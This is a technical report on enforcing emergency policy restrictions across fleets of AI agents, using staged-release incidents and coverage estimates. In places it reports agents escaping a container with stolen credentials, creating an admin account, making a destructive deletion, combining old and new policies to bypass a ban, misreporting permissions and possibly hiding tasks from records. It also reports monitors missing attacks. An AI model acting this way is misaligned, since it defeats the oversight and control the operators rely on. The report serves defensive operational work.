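The 91.2% is less alarming than it looks, because the OpenClaw name was only four days old. But four days is a long delay for an emergency restriction, and the old copies lacked at least one. The first release called OpenClaw removed the option to run the assistant's gateway without a password or token. Cruz found that Moltbot installations were still rising after that release, so some people were apparently installing a version without the restriction.

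The two firms used different methods, so the fall from 91.2% to 78.0% does not measure how fast people upgraded. Scans of a single port miss many copies. Hunt.io found only 47.3% of its panels on the default port that Cruz scanned.

Estimates of the share of copies that were vulnerable vary even more. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives 35.4%, while SiliconANGLE (2026) reports 63% from the same firm's research. All these samples leave out agents behind company firewalls, and IT departments may update those agents more reliably.

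A longer study, *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), covered Ollama, a program that runs language models on a person's own machine. Ollama is a model server rather than an agent, but its users also have to install updates themselves. The study scanned every IPv4 internet address daily for a year and found 152,137 that exposed Ollama. For each of five security fixes, it followed the addresses running an older version. By the end of the year, between 0.43% and 2.90% of those addresses had upgraded, and between 30% and 65% had disappeared.

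The overall share of installations without one of the fixes fell from 61% to 41% in two months. Xu and colleagues attribute most of the decline to old installations disappearing and new ones appearing with later versions. Their method may miss some upgrades because it counts a machine that updates and moves to a new address as a disappearance. Other agent infrastructure changes as quickly. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 193 of 464 exposed MCP servers were unreachable about three days later.

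Turnover could mislead the travel company in the same way. Suppose 800 of its 4,000 sessions run software that cannot read the new rule, and staff open another 1,200 sessions on the current version. The outdated share falls from 20% to about 15%, although all 800 are still outdated. The company should track those 800 sessions individually until each has updated or closed.

### Writing rules for a mixed fleet

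The travel company cannot rewrite its old software in the first hour of an emergency, so it has to prepare most of the following measures in advance. They are listed from least to most disruptive, except the last, which determines when the company can lift a ban.

**An emergency rule should use only features that the oldest version in service supports**, such as a plain list of banned tools. Such rules are less precise, so the company can ban the lookup but cannot make an old agent remove passport numbers from the results. It also has to keep a copy of every version still in use and test the rule on each. The policy server could instead send a detailed rule to new agents and a simple one to old agents, but then someone has to make sure that both rules block the leak.

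If an agent's software cannot interpret a restriction, it should refuse the action concerned. Web certificates already work this way. An issuer can mark part of a certificate as critical, and software that does not recognise that part must reject the certificate. Developers cannot assume that existing agent tools are this strict. *MCPGuard* (2026) sent malformed values to 32 public MCP servers during the opening exchange, and all of them accepted the values.

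This measure takes up staff time whenever the company adds a new kind of restriction. If 800 old agents each make ten lookups an hour, a restriction they cannot read sends 8,000 booking questions an hour to staff. A misspelled restriction could make every agent in the fleet send its questions to staff. The software can limit the damage by blocking only the tool the restriction names, so cancellations and refunds continue. It should ignore any permission it does not recognise.

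A policy can **declare a minimum version**, the earliest software version able to enforce it, so that older agents stop and ask for an update. Someone has to work out the right version for each kind of rule, because setting it too high stops agents that would have obeyed and setting it too low lets through agents that won't. The check also works only if the old software already includes it, and it may come too late for work in progress. For example, Claude Code's minimum-version setting does not end sessions that are already running.

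**Refusing clients below the minimum.** A server can make the check instead, so that the old software does not have to cooperate. The gateway or the booking system should refuse an old agent's calls, rather than the policy server. If the policy server turns away an old agent that fails stale, the agent keeps using its stored policy, which makes things worse. The company must also leave the update service open so that the agent can recover.

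Agents that are too old stop working while they update. If 200 agents each take 20 minutes to update, the company loses about 67 agent-hours, and far more if the update fails. An agent also normally reports its own version, so a user who has altered the software can make it report a false one.

**The coarse rule should stay in place until agents have shown they can apply the new one.** By the afternoon, the travel company may want to replace its ban with a rule that allows lookups but removes passport numbers. If it deletes the ban when it publishes the new rule, an agent that ignores the new setting will have no restriction. A confirmation that the policy has loaded is not enough, because software that ignores a setting also reports success. The company can test each agent by having it look up an invented booking and checking whether its software removes the invented passport number.

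If the company waits for every agent before it lifts the ban anywhere, staff may have to keep handling 40,000 lookups an hour until the next morning because one laptop is closed. If it lifts the ban for each agent separately, some agents will serve customers faster than others for a while, and the company has to record which agents are still under the ban.

### When agents on different policies share work

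Agents in a mixed fleet can together bypass a restriction even though each follows its own rules. Suppose an agent whose new policy bars it from fetching a stranger's passport details asks a helper still on the old policy to "find this customer's itinerary". The old policy allows the helper to look up bookings, so it looks up the stranger's booking and returns the passport details to the first agent.

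The risk grows with the number of helpers. If a share s of the fleet has the old policy and an agent picks n helpers at random, then:

**chance that at least one helper has the old policy = 1 − (1 − s)^n**

If 5% of the fleet is out of date and a job uses ten helpers chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them is out of date is about 40%. Coverage of 95% across the fleet is therefore a poor measure of how many shared jobs run entirely on the new version.

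Two policies running at once can also allow something that each was meant to prevent. For example, the old policy might let agents read passport numbers in bookings but not send e-mail to outside addresses, while the new policy does the reverse. An agent still on the old policy could then read a passport number and pass it to an agent on the new one, which could e-mail it to a stranger.

When agents running different policy versions share a task, the safest rule is to allow only what both policies permit. *Deny Without Disabling* found in tests that models often misreport permissions when they pass work along, so the software should attach the sender's policy version and restrictions to the task. An agent running an old version may ignore the attachment, so the sender's software should also check the receiving agent's version before handing over the task. These checks will leave some tasks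 with no eligible agent. Two agents could also pass a task back and forth indefinitely, so the software should limit the number of hand-offs and give the task to a person when it reaches the limit.

An agent on the old policy may also send a new one a summary that already contains a passport number, and a ban on the lookup tool does not block incoming messages. The company can have its software hold or filter results from agents that have not confirmed the ban. If an outside partner's agent does not report its policy version, the company can control only what it sends to that agent and what it accepts back.

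The gateway would refuse the helper's lookup too, but it does not inspect messages that agents send directly to one another.

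## Releasing to a few agents first or to all at once

The travel company tried its ban on 40 agents for half an hour before releasing it to the other 3,960, which could still leak passport details in the meantime. Skipping the trial would have ended the leak sooner, but a mistake in the rule would have reached every agent at once. Between July 2024 and December 2025, CrowdStrike, Google and Cloudflare each caused a large outage by sending out a small change too quickly. Their incident reports give enough detail to estimate how long a trial has to last.

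### How a staged release works

In a staged release, software checks how the first machines behave before it sends the change to more of them. If the results fall outside limits set by engineers, it restores the earlier version. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes how the company releases new software this way. Each team decides which measurements would show that a release has failed, how quickly to widen the release and what to do if it fails. The software goes first to Cloudflare's own employees and then to a growing percentage of customers, starting with those on free plans. If a check fails, the reversal starts automatically.

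The first group has to be large enough for a fault to show. If a fault breaks a share q of all agents and the first group contains n agents chosen at random:

**chance that the first group includes a broken agent = 1 − (1 − q)^n**

A fault that breaks one agent in 100 has only a 33% chance of appearing among the travel company's 40 trial agents, but it would almost certainly appear among 1,000. Even a large group can miss a fault if the agents are badly chosen. If a rule fails only on old software, a trial on the company engineers' up-to-date laptops won't reveal the problem, however many laptops take part. The first group should include every software version in service.

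Health checks are harder to design for a ban than for ordinary software, because a working ban makes some calls fail. Among the 40 trial agents, refused lookups should rise from none to about 400 an hour. A check that counted all refusals would flag this as a fault and withdraw the ban. The company should instead watch for changes that the ban should not cause, such as crashes, fewer completed refunds, or refused calls to other tools.

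Automatically reversing a safety update also carries a risk that reversing an ordinary release doesn't. Joyner, McCune and colleagues point out in *Design for Recovery*, a chapter of a 2020 book by Google engineers, that rolling back an unstable release can bring back a security flaw. If the travel company's software reverses a faulty ban, the agents can leak again. The company could prepare a cruder restriction to use instead, such as sending all booking questions to staff.

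### CrowdStrike's 21st field

CrowdStrike's security program, which it calls a sensor, runs on its customers' computers. CrowdStrike releases new versions of the sensor in stages, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sends small files of detection rules so that existing sensors can recognise new kinds of attack. Before July 2024, CrowdStrike did not release these files in stages, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

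On July 19, 2024, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released a file containing two new rules, and Windows computers that received it began to crash. The company withdrew the file 78 minutes later.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a type of rule that had 21 fields, when the sensor supplied values for only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value in the last field, so the sensor never checked it. One of the new rules required a particular value in that field, which made the sensor read past the end of its list. Because the sensor runs in the Windows kernel, the error crashed the whole computer.

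CrowdStrike released the new rules without first trying them in the sensor itself because earlier checks and releases had gone well. A program that checks rules before release had approved them, but it was written on the assumption that the sensor would supply all 21 values. Automated tests had passed, but all 12 test cases used the wildcard. Four earlier rules of the same type had also worked for customers since March.

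Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but didn't repair those that had. Many of these crashed each time they started, so staff had to fix them by hand. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that by July 29, ten days after the update, about 99% as many Windows sensors were online as before it. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the repair was close to complete.

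CrowdStrike now sends each new set of rules to a small group, then to successively larger ones, pausing between groups to collect data. Customers can also choose when and where to accept rules. A short trial would very probably have caught the July fault, because affected computers crashed the next time Windows reported a certain common kind of event.

A faulty policy could cause the same trouble for agents. If it crashes the agent's software at startup, and that software also fetches policies, the agent cannot receive a correction. The travel company should use a separate program to fetch policies, one that keeps working when an agent crashes.

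### Google Cloud's blank fields

Google Cloud uses a program called Service Control to check customers' requests against policies on access and usage limits. The program's failure caused an outage that disrupted Ventrata's checkout. Ventrata's notice, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), reproduces Google's full report on the failure.

On May 29, 2025, Google added code for a new kind of usage check to Service Control. It released the code region by region without trouble, because no existing policy made it run. On June 12, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy change with some blank fields entered the system. Google's databases copied the change worldwide within seconds, and Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region when it read the blank fields.

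| Time from the start | Progress |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Engineers were investigating |
| 10 minutes | They had found the cause and were preparing a kill switch |
| 25 minutes | The switch was ready to roll out |
| 40 minutes | The switch was in place everywhere, and smaller regions were recovering |
| Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | The large Iowa region had recovered |

The developers had built the kill switch into the new code, but engineers still took about 15 minutes to prepare it and another 15 to roll it out. An operator that relies on a kill switch should measure the time from the decision to use it until it takes effect on the last machine.

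Iowa took longer because all its copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database they read from. Google had not added the random delays that prevent such a surge. Google could not post a public notice for about an hour because the outage had taken down its status page.

Google had released the code in stages, but not the data that triggered it. The travel company could make the same mistake by rolling out new agent software over several weeks and then sending all agents the first rule that uses a new feature at once. It should include a sample rule that uses the feature in every stage of the software release. Google has since promised to release such data gradually, with time to detect problems. It also plans to let requests through when a check itself fails, which may suit a usage limit but would reopen the passport leak.

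### Cloudflare's two outages

Cloudflare uses a model to score how likely each web request is to come from a bot. The model reads a file listing the traits it should consider. A database query regenerates this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare quickly sends it to its whole network so it can respond to new bots.

On November 18, 2025, at 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare staff changed who could see certain database tables. A query then returned duplicate entries, and the file built from its results grew from about 60 traits to more than the 200 that the traffic software could load (Cloudflare, 2025). The newer version of that software returned errors to visitors. The older version kept working but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who used the score to block bots would have turned away real people.

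The fault was harder to diagnose because staff were making the database change gradually. Only the updated parts of the database produced bad files, so every five minutes the network might recover or fail again. Staff suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, happened to go down at the same time.

The first errors appeared at 11:28, and an automated test caught them three minutes later. At 13:05 engineers reduced the damage by routing two services around the problem. They stopped producing new files at 14:24 and sent out a good one by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors. The last services recovered at 17:06.

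A gradual change can therefore produce a file that reaches everyone at once. If the travel company builds its list of permitted tools automatically from a staff directory, it has to stage the finished list as well as changes to the directory, and its software should reject a list that suddenly doubles in size. Frequent updates complicate staging, because if a file changes every five minutes and takes 45 minutes to reach everyone, about nine versions will be spreading at once.

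Cloudflare planned to add more global kill switches after its November outage, but an existing kill switch caused its next outage on December 5.

That week, researchers had disclosed a serious flaw in React, software that many websites use. To protect its customers, Cloudflare began to inspect up to 1 megabyte of each request instead of 128 kilobytes. It released this change gradually. Staff then noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. They didn't need the tool at the time, so they turned it off with the kill switch, whose delivery system did not release changes in stages (Cloudflare, 2025).

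The change went out at 08:47 UTC and had reached the whole network by 08:48. The switch correctly skipped the tool's test rules, but later code still looked for their results and failed when there were none. Websites that used both the older traffic software and Cloudflare's standard set of security rules began returning errors. These sites accounted for 28% of the HTTP traffic Cloudflare served.

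Staff had followed a written procedure, and the kill switch had worked in earlier incidents. The error had been in the code for years, but nobody had ever used the switch on a rule whose action was to run another set of rules.

Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50. Staff sent out the reversal at 09:11, and it took full effect a minute later. The outage lasted 25 minutes, and 21 of them passed between the alert and the start of the reversal. Cloudflare says that in both outages its security controls kept staff from tools they needed, and that some internal systems had failed along with the network. If software had started the reversal at the first alert, the December outage might have lasted about four minutes.

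### Faults that stages miss

The controls that enforce a staged release can also fail. Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine (GCE) issue impacting multiple dependent GCP services across zones* (2025) describes a change that mistakenly turned off a feature flag, a setting that switches part of a program on or off. This flag controlled how Google's systems reported the state of virtual machines. Google requires such changes to spread gradually, but the checks that enforce this did not run.

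The incident began at 20:23 Pacific time on May 19, 2025, and lasted 8 hours and 42 minutes. Monitoring alerted engineers after 45 minutes, but they did not start the rollback, which took 26 minutes, until more than six hours later. An operator can test its own controls by sending a deliberately faulty rule to a few test agents and confirming that the release stops.

The closest published case to an agent policy update is a failure in a safety filter that serves all of Google's Gemini models. On February 27, 2026, a configuration change caused the filter to lose capacity when it received certain requests, according to Google Cloud (2026). Customers received errors for 1 hour and 58 minutes, and the fault disrupted Google products that businesses use to build customer-service agents. Engineers received an alert after 17 minutes, restored the earlier configuration and added capacity. Google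 did not publish how quickly the change spread, but it promised mandatory checks during future rollouts.

The table gives times from the release or the first errors, depending on what each company published.

| Incident | Spread | First alert or response | Main recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | To Windows computers online during a 78-minute period | Not published | Up to 10 days |
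| Google Cloud, May 2025 | Rapid; no figure | 45 minutes | 7 hours 32 minutes |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Seconds | 2 minutes | 40 minutes; up to 2 hours 40 minutes in Iowa |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | New file every 5 minutes | 3 minutes | 3 hours 2 minutes |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | 1 minute | 3 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Gemini safety filter, February 2026 | Not published | 17 minutes | 1 hour 58 minutes |

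Three of the five published alerts came within three minutes. A five-minute first stage might have caught those three faults, but extending it to 15 minutes would not have caught the other two. The sample is small, and these faults were unusually serious and affected far more machines than a first stage would include, so alerts might take longer in a real first stage.

A gradual release can fail to expose a fault for months. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a series of outages in November 2026. Microsoft attributed its outage partly to a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun deploying gradually over the summer. The defect stayed hidden until it caused a failure during a later server upgrade.

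The same report links some disruption to hurried patching. AI tools have been finding security flaws, and organisations have been rushing to fix them before attackers strike. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that some systems failed to come back up after the National Security Agency patched flaws in PHP, a programming language. The agency said only that the network went down during scheduled maintenance. The Trump administration said there was no sign that the November outages were connected.

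A staged release also carries a risk, because an attacker who obtains the new rule from an early machine can use it to attack the machines still waiting for it. According to Grantham-Philips and colleagues, Google has warned that attackers use AI to study security patches and find the flaws they fix.

### What Cloudflare changed

When Cloudflare wrote its recovery plan in December 2025, a customer's configuration change could reach 90% of Cloudflare's servers within seconds, and the company's own staff used the same system. Cloudflare concluded that this speed was often useful but "rarely necessary". Its *Code Orange* (May 1, 2026) announced that the resulting work was complete.

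Cloudflare's new system, Snapstone, now releases configuration in stages, checks the network's health during each release and automatically reverses a change that causes problems. It can handle both a data file like November's and a control flag like December's. Cloudflare also runs separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. In the part of its network that runs customers' programs, changes reach free customers first and roll out more slowly to the most critical groups. Staff started more than 50 releases there in one week, and several were often spreading at once.

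If a Cloudflare server receives configuration it cannot read, it now keeps the last good version where possible. If no good version of the bot file is available, Cloudflare chose to let traffic through. An agent with no good version of its safety policy usually needs to block actions instead.

Cloudflare has also changed its emergency access. Previously, only a few people could bypass the normal login systems in an emergency, and they could reach few tools. Cloudflare created backup access to 18 important services and practised using it with more than 200 staff on April 7, 2026. Google has long made similar preparations. Its *Emergency Response* describes an incident in which a configuration change crashed an entire fleet and many internal tools, and some engineers moved to secure rooms with backup access to the live systems.

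Cloudflare says these changes would have prevented both global outages. That is plausible, since either fault would have shown up on the first few servers, but the company hasn't published results from a comparable fault since. While the work was still under way, another configuration change caused an outage by accidentally withdrawing the internet routes of some customers who use their own IP addresses (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*). *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2026), an outside observer's blog post, notes that the change was part of an effort to improve reliability.

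Cloudflare says "in most cases" its internal changes no longer reach the network instantly. It does not list the exceptions or say how long a staged change takes, so its reforms do not show how quickly a company can stage an urgent restriction.

### The cost of waiting for 100,000 agents

Suppose a vendor with 100,000 agents has an emergency restriction ready. It can send the rule to everyone at once, or to 1% immediately, 10% after 15 minutes and 100% after 45 minutes. Each percentage includes the agents already reached. If delivery is instant, staging leaves these agents unprotected:

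- From 0 to 15 minutes, 99,000 agents for a quarter of an hour, or 24,750 agent-hours.
- From 15 to 45 minutes, 90,000 agents for half an hour, or 45,000 agent-hours.

The total is 69,750 agent-hours, or about 42 minutes per agent on average. In exchange, a fault that the vendor catches in the first stage breaks 1,000 agents instead of 100,000.

To compare the two choices, let h be the average harm from one unprotected agent-hour, b the cost of breaking one agent, and p the probability that the rule has a fault the first stage would catch. The expected costs are:

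**staged release = 69,750h + 1,000pb**

**release to everyone at once = 100,000pb**

The two are equal when 99,000pb = 69,750h, so:

**break-even p = 0.70 × h/b**

Staging is cheaper than releasing to all agents at once if the probability that the rule is faulty is above a break-even point. Suppose an agent without the rule does $1 of harm an hour on average, and breaking an agent costs $20 in lost work and repairs. The break-even probability is then about 3.5%.

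Shorter stages would avoid much of the delay that staging causes. If the vendor tried the rule on 1% of agents for five minutes and then released it to everyone, 99,000 agents would wait five minutes, for a total of 8,250 agent-hours, 88% less than under the longer schedule. The break-even probability would fall to 0.083 × h/b, or about 0.4% in the example.

| Harm per unprotected agent-hour, as a share of the cost of breaking one agent | Break-even for three stages over 45 minutes | Break-even for one five-minute trial |
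|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.07% | 0.008% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.08% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 7% | 0.8% |

Fleet size cancels out of these figures only if each broken agent does the same amount of harm, however many break. In practice, staff may be able to cover for 1,000 broken agents but not for 100,000, so breaking the whole fleet would do more than 100 times as much harm as breaking 1% of it, which favours a staged release.

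The formula also leaves out the time agents remain unprotected while engineers repair a faulty rule. If the repair takes an hour and the vendor then stages the corrected rule again, the break-even probability in the $20 example rises from 3.5% to about 3.8%. Including this time matters more when the harm is severe. If an unprotected hour costs more than about 51% as much as breaking an agent, releasing to all agents at once is cheaper than the longer schedule, however likely a fault is. This assumes that broken agents stop, and so cannot leak anything, rather than carrying on without a policy.

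The probability of a fault is the hardest number to estimate. CrowdStrike had released four rules of the same type without trouble before another caused the crashes. Four successes are weak evidence, because even if half of all such rules were faulty, four in a row would work 6% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of releases are faulty, an operator would need 299 in a row without a fault, assuming that each is equally risky. At five emergency restrictions a year, that would take about 60 years.

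### A separate route for emergencies

Some emergencies may justify skipping the usual release stages. An operator could set up a separate emergency route for updates that only add restrictions, and require two people to approve each use. Staff would need to test the route's switches and the steps for reversing an update before anyone uses it.

An update route that can only remove permissions cannot give an agent new powers, even if an attacker gains control of the route. But a change that looks like a restriction may allow something that was previously blocked. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) studies permissions that an agent can use only a limited number of times. In one example, an agent may delete file A once and file B once, and the software checks the permission for B first. If an administrator widens that permission to cover either file, the agent uses it up when it deletes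 A and then cannot delete B. Narrowing the permission again would let the agent delete A and then B. An emergency route should therefore accept only outright bans, which no other permission can override.

Software can check some changes before release. Shivakumar and colleagues tested their method on 51 revisions they wrote themselves. It approved all 21 that kept existing tasks working and none of the 30 that broke one. The method assumes that agents make one call at a time. It also does not check whether a revision is safe, since a revision can preserve every task and still allow the agent to send an unwanted second e-mail.

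Two-person approval guards against a hasty or malicious individual. Joyner and colleagues report that a meaningful minority of Google's outages from 2015 to 2018 came from one person's action that no safety check had covered. But if the second person takes ten minutes to respond, 100,000 agents spend another 16,667 agent-hours unprotected, about twice as many as the five-minute trial adds. The operator can avoid most of this delay by letting one engineer start the trial alone and requiring the second approval before the rule goes to everyone.

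Cloudflare's December outage is a good test of these conditions, because it happened during an emergency and involved a kill switch.

| Condition | What happened on December 5 | Likely effect of the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Only restrictions | Staff turned off an internal testing tool that they did not need | The change would have gone through the ordinary stages |
| A tested switch | The switch had worked before, but never on this kind of rule | A test on this kind of rule and the older software would have exposed the error |
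| Two-person approval | Staff followed the written procedure | Probably none, since the error had gone unnoticed for years |
| A tested reversal | The reversal took about a minute but began 21 minutes after the alert | A much shorter outage, if staff could have started it sooner |

Limiting the route to restrictions would have prevented the outage only by luck, because an urgent ban made with the same switch on the same kind of rule would have qualified and caused the same error. Testing the switch would have helped more, but only if the tests covered every kind of rule and every software version. Cloudflare's staff had good reason to think their kill switch worked, so an operator should not skip the trial merely because it trusts the switch.

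Joyner and colleagues argue against a separate emergency system and recommend that emergency releases use the "regular push system turned up to maximum". Engineers would build the system to run as fast as they might ever need and slow it down for ordinary changes. Staff would use the same software every day and find its faults before an emergency. The operator could also speed up a release already in progress. If the vendor learned after 15 minutes that attackers had begun exploiting the flaw, it could send the rule to everyone immediately and avoid the remaining 45,000 unprotected agent-hours.

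The one serious weakness of a shared system is that it may itself be part of the emergency. Cloudflare's staff lost access to their tools when they needed them. Backup access solves this without a second delivery system, as long as staff practise using it. Most operators would probably do best with one delivery system that has a fast setting for bans, plus a separate way to log in and operate it.

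The receiving software can provide a final safeguard. Joyner and colleagues describe servers that receive lists of revoked credentials and refuse any list that revokes their own. A list that revoked every server's credentials would have no effect. An attacker could still disable half the servers, but the other half could repair the damage. Agents could similarly reject any policy that cuts them off from the policy server. The policy server could also require another approval for a ban covering more than a few tools.

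For the travel company, this would mean sending the ban at 11:00 to 40 agents that together run every software version in service. Software would watch for crashes and unexpected refusals while the on-call engineer contacted a second person. If the software had found no problems and the second person had approved by 11:05, the gateway would apply the ban to every agent, 25 minutes sooner than under the original plan. The other 3,960 agents would spend about 1,650 fewer agent-hours able to call the leaking tool, or about 16,500 fewer lookups at their usual rate.

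## Estimating and testing how long full coverage takes

The travel company's revised plan can protect every agent at once because all lookups pass through one gateway. Many fleets have no single enforcement point, so the operator has to estimate coverage for each group of agents and add the results. It then has to test the estimate, because any agents it forgot are missing from both the estimate and the rollout.

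### Coverage of a mixed fleet

Suppose a larger travel operator has 10,000 agents and the same leaking lookup, and it publishes a ban at 14:00. About 800 of the agents running at any time are automated build jobs, each of which starts from an image, a saved disk that includes the policy.

| Group | Agents | When the ban applies |
|---|---|---|
| Checked on a server at every action | 6,000 | Almost at once |
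| Poll for the policy every hour | 3,000 | Spread evenly over the next hour |
| Build jobs that start from a nightly image | 800 | From 02:00, when the next image is ready |
| Offline or unreachable | 200 | Unknown |

If t is the time in hours since publication, then for the first hour:

**coverage = 60% + 30% × t**

Coverage is 62.5% after five minutes, 75% after half an hour and 90% after an hour. It stays there until 02:00, when the new image raises it to 98%. Coverage therefore passes 50% at once but takes 12 hours to pass 95%. It cannot reach 99% until somebody deals with at least 100 of the unreachable agents.

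Even a check at every action has some delay, because the server doing the checking first has to receive the ban. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) measured this delay for a server that polled for revocations every five seconds. The server began refusing all revoked requests after 2.6 seconds on average and 5.2 seconds at most. At the average delay, the 6,000 agents would spend a total of about four agent-hours under the old rule, which is small enough to leave out of the estimate.

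The other groups spend far longer under the old rule. Suppose 100 of the unreachable agents are switched off, and the other 100 cannot reach the policy server but can still call the lookup. Over the first 24 hours, the agents that poll spend 1,500 agent-hours under the old rule, the build jobs 9,600 and the unreachable agents 2,400, for a total of 13,500. The build jobs account for 71% of that total, although they make up 8% of the fleet.

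### Faster polling, a gateway or revoked credentials

The operator could poll every five minutes, put a gateway in front of the booking system, or cancel the passwords agents use to log in to it. To compare these, suppose half the build jobs and all the unreachable agents have their own passwords and so would bypass a gateway. The gateway applies a ban within a minute. A cancelled password stops working after 15 minutes, close to the median delay Leon measured for deleted Google API keys.

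| Change | Blocked after 5 minutes | Blocked after 1 hour | Agent-hours under the old rule in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 90% | 13,500 |
| Polling every 5 minutes | 90% | 90% | 12,125 |
| Gateway | 94% | 94% | About 7,260 |
| Cancelling every password | 62.5% | 100% | About 880 |
| Gateway, and cancelling only the passwords that bypass it | 94% | 100% | About 180 |

Faster polling greatly improves the five-minute figure but removes only 10% of the exposure, because it doesn't affect the build jobs. Cancelling every password removes 93%, more than any other single change. It is also the most disruptive change, because all 10,000 agents need those passwords to cancel trips and issue refunds. The gateway is less disruptive because it blocks only the lookup. Combining the gateway with a narrower cancellation gives the best result, but the operator must have kept a record of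 which agents hold their own passwords.

An easier remedy for build jobs is to have each one fetch the policy when it starts. If jobs lasted half an hour, this would reduce their exposure from 9,600 agent-hours to about 200.

### Adding detection and decision

Until somebody publishes the ban, all 9,900 working agents can call the lookup, so each hour spent noticing the leak and deciding what to do adds 9,900 agent-hours of exposure. Taking 82 minutes to detect the leak and decide adds as much exposure as the first day of delivery. Deciding ten minutes sooner prevents 1,650 agent-hours of exposure, more than faster polling does.

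At the travel company's rates of ten lookups an hour and one leak per hundred lookups, the figures are:

| Period | Agent-hours | Lookups under the old rule | Expected leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour of detection and decision | 9,900 | 99,000 | 990 |
| First hour after publication | 2,400 | 24,000 | 240 |
| Next 23 hours | 11,100 | 111,000 | 1,110 |

An hour is an ambitious target. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a similar target for the company's own training runs and evaluations. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

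OpenAI adopted these targets after a much slower response. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, a security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19, 2026, and staff began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. During that time, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of the machine beneath their container. The same delay in the 10,000-agent fleet would add about 55,000 agent-hours of exposure, four times the amount from a day of delivery.

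Even that figure depends on when timing starts. An alert on June 27 had already led staff to an evaluation of the same kind, but they advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. A drill should therefore start timing at the first harmful event, because timing from the alert the operator acted on leaves out any earlier alerts it dismissed.

Some events never raise an alert. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a test of Anthropic's monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, each tried ten times. Half of the attacks went undetected in all ten tries, and only eight were caught every time. For harms its monitors miss, an operator should estimate the delay from how long customers or outsiders take to report them.

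Averages are also inadequate for actions that do all their damage at once. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Your company's AI could delete everything in 9 seconds*, describes an agent that gained elevated permissions and made a destructive deletion in nine seconds. None of the changes in the table would have taken effect in time, so the operator has to block such actions in advance.

### Listing every agent

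Coverage is the fraction of agents that have been updated, and the total number of agents is often harder to establish than the number updated. OpenAI's staff reported by July 23 that they had shut down all workloads using the family of models involved in the break-in. On July 29 they found and stopped a low-traffic version from the same family that was still running, so their coverage had been incomplete for six days without their knowing it.

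A register of approved agents will miss any that staff started without approval. The operator can look for these in records that an agent cannot avoid creating:

- the booking system's log of every account that has called it in the past month
- the list of passwords, keys and tokens issued for it
- the model companies' bills, which show use by each key
- the dispatch system's record of jobs and the subagents they started

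Suppose the register lists 10,000 agents and these records reveal another 400. If 9,800 agents have the ban, coverage is about 94%, not 98%. ServiceNow sells a product that, according to Fortune (2026), finds and lists every agent, model and MCP server in a company, including those on other companies' clouds. A buyer can test this by starting a few unregistered agents and seeing how many it finds.

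The list also needs to show how active each agent is. If each build job made 100 lookups an hour while other agents made 10, the build jobs would make nearly half of all lookups. After an hour, the ban would apply to 90% of agents but only 53% of lookups.

### A policy received and a policy enforced

An agent can report that it has the new policy and still break it. The operator should record which of these states each agent has reached:

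| State | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Received | The agent reports policy version 42 | The software has stored the file without loading it |
| Loaded | The part that checks tool calls reports version 42 | It may ignore a setting it does not recognise |
| Enforced | The agent's software refuses a harmless test call and gives version 42 as the reason | The agent may have another route to the same data |

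A harmless test call could request an invented booking that contains an invented passport number. The agent's software can make the call, as long as the call follows the same path as one the model proposes. If a separate monitoring program makes the call, the result shows only that the monitoring program complies with the ban.

A failed call is weak evidence on its own, because the booking system may be down. The software should also make a call that the policy permits, such as opening a made-up refund, and confirm that it succeeds. It should then try the banned lookup by any other route the agent has, such as a browser or a script.

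An agent that sends no report may still be leaking passport details if only its reporting component has failed. The operator should count it as uncovered until there is other evidence of coverage, such as an expired lease, a cancelled password or a refusal in the booking system's own log.

If testing every agent is impractical, the operator can test a sample. If 299 agents chosen at random from the full list all refuse the test call, the operator can be 95% confident that coverage is at least 99%. An agent that does not respond counts as a failure. Excluding such agents would overstate coverage, since a sample of 299 from this fleet would include about six of the unreachable agents.

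Stopping agents altogether requires further checks. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends looking for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access, any of which could let the work continue or restart. Agents must not be able to edit the records used for these checks, because they could hide their own tasks. If the records are incomplete, the operator may have to stop unrelated work as well. In OpenAI's case, the remaining access included an administrator account that an agent had created during the break-in. Staff deleted the account more than seven hours after they began stopping the evaluation.

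### Running a drill

A drill can measure all of this without interrupting customers. The operator gives every agent a dummy tool that looks up invented bookings and uses the same software, network and type of password as the real one. At a time staff do not know in advance, preferably at night or on a weekend, the dummy tool starts returning the wrong traveller's invented passport number. Staff then have to notice the error, decide on a ban and apply it to the dummy tool.

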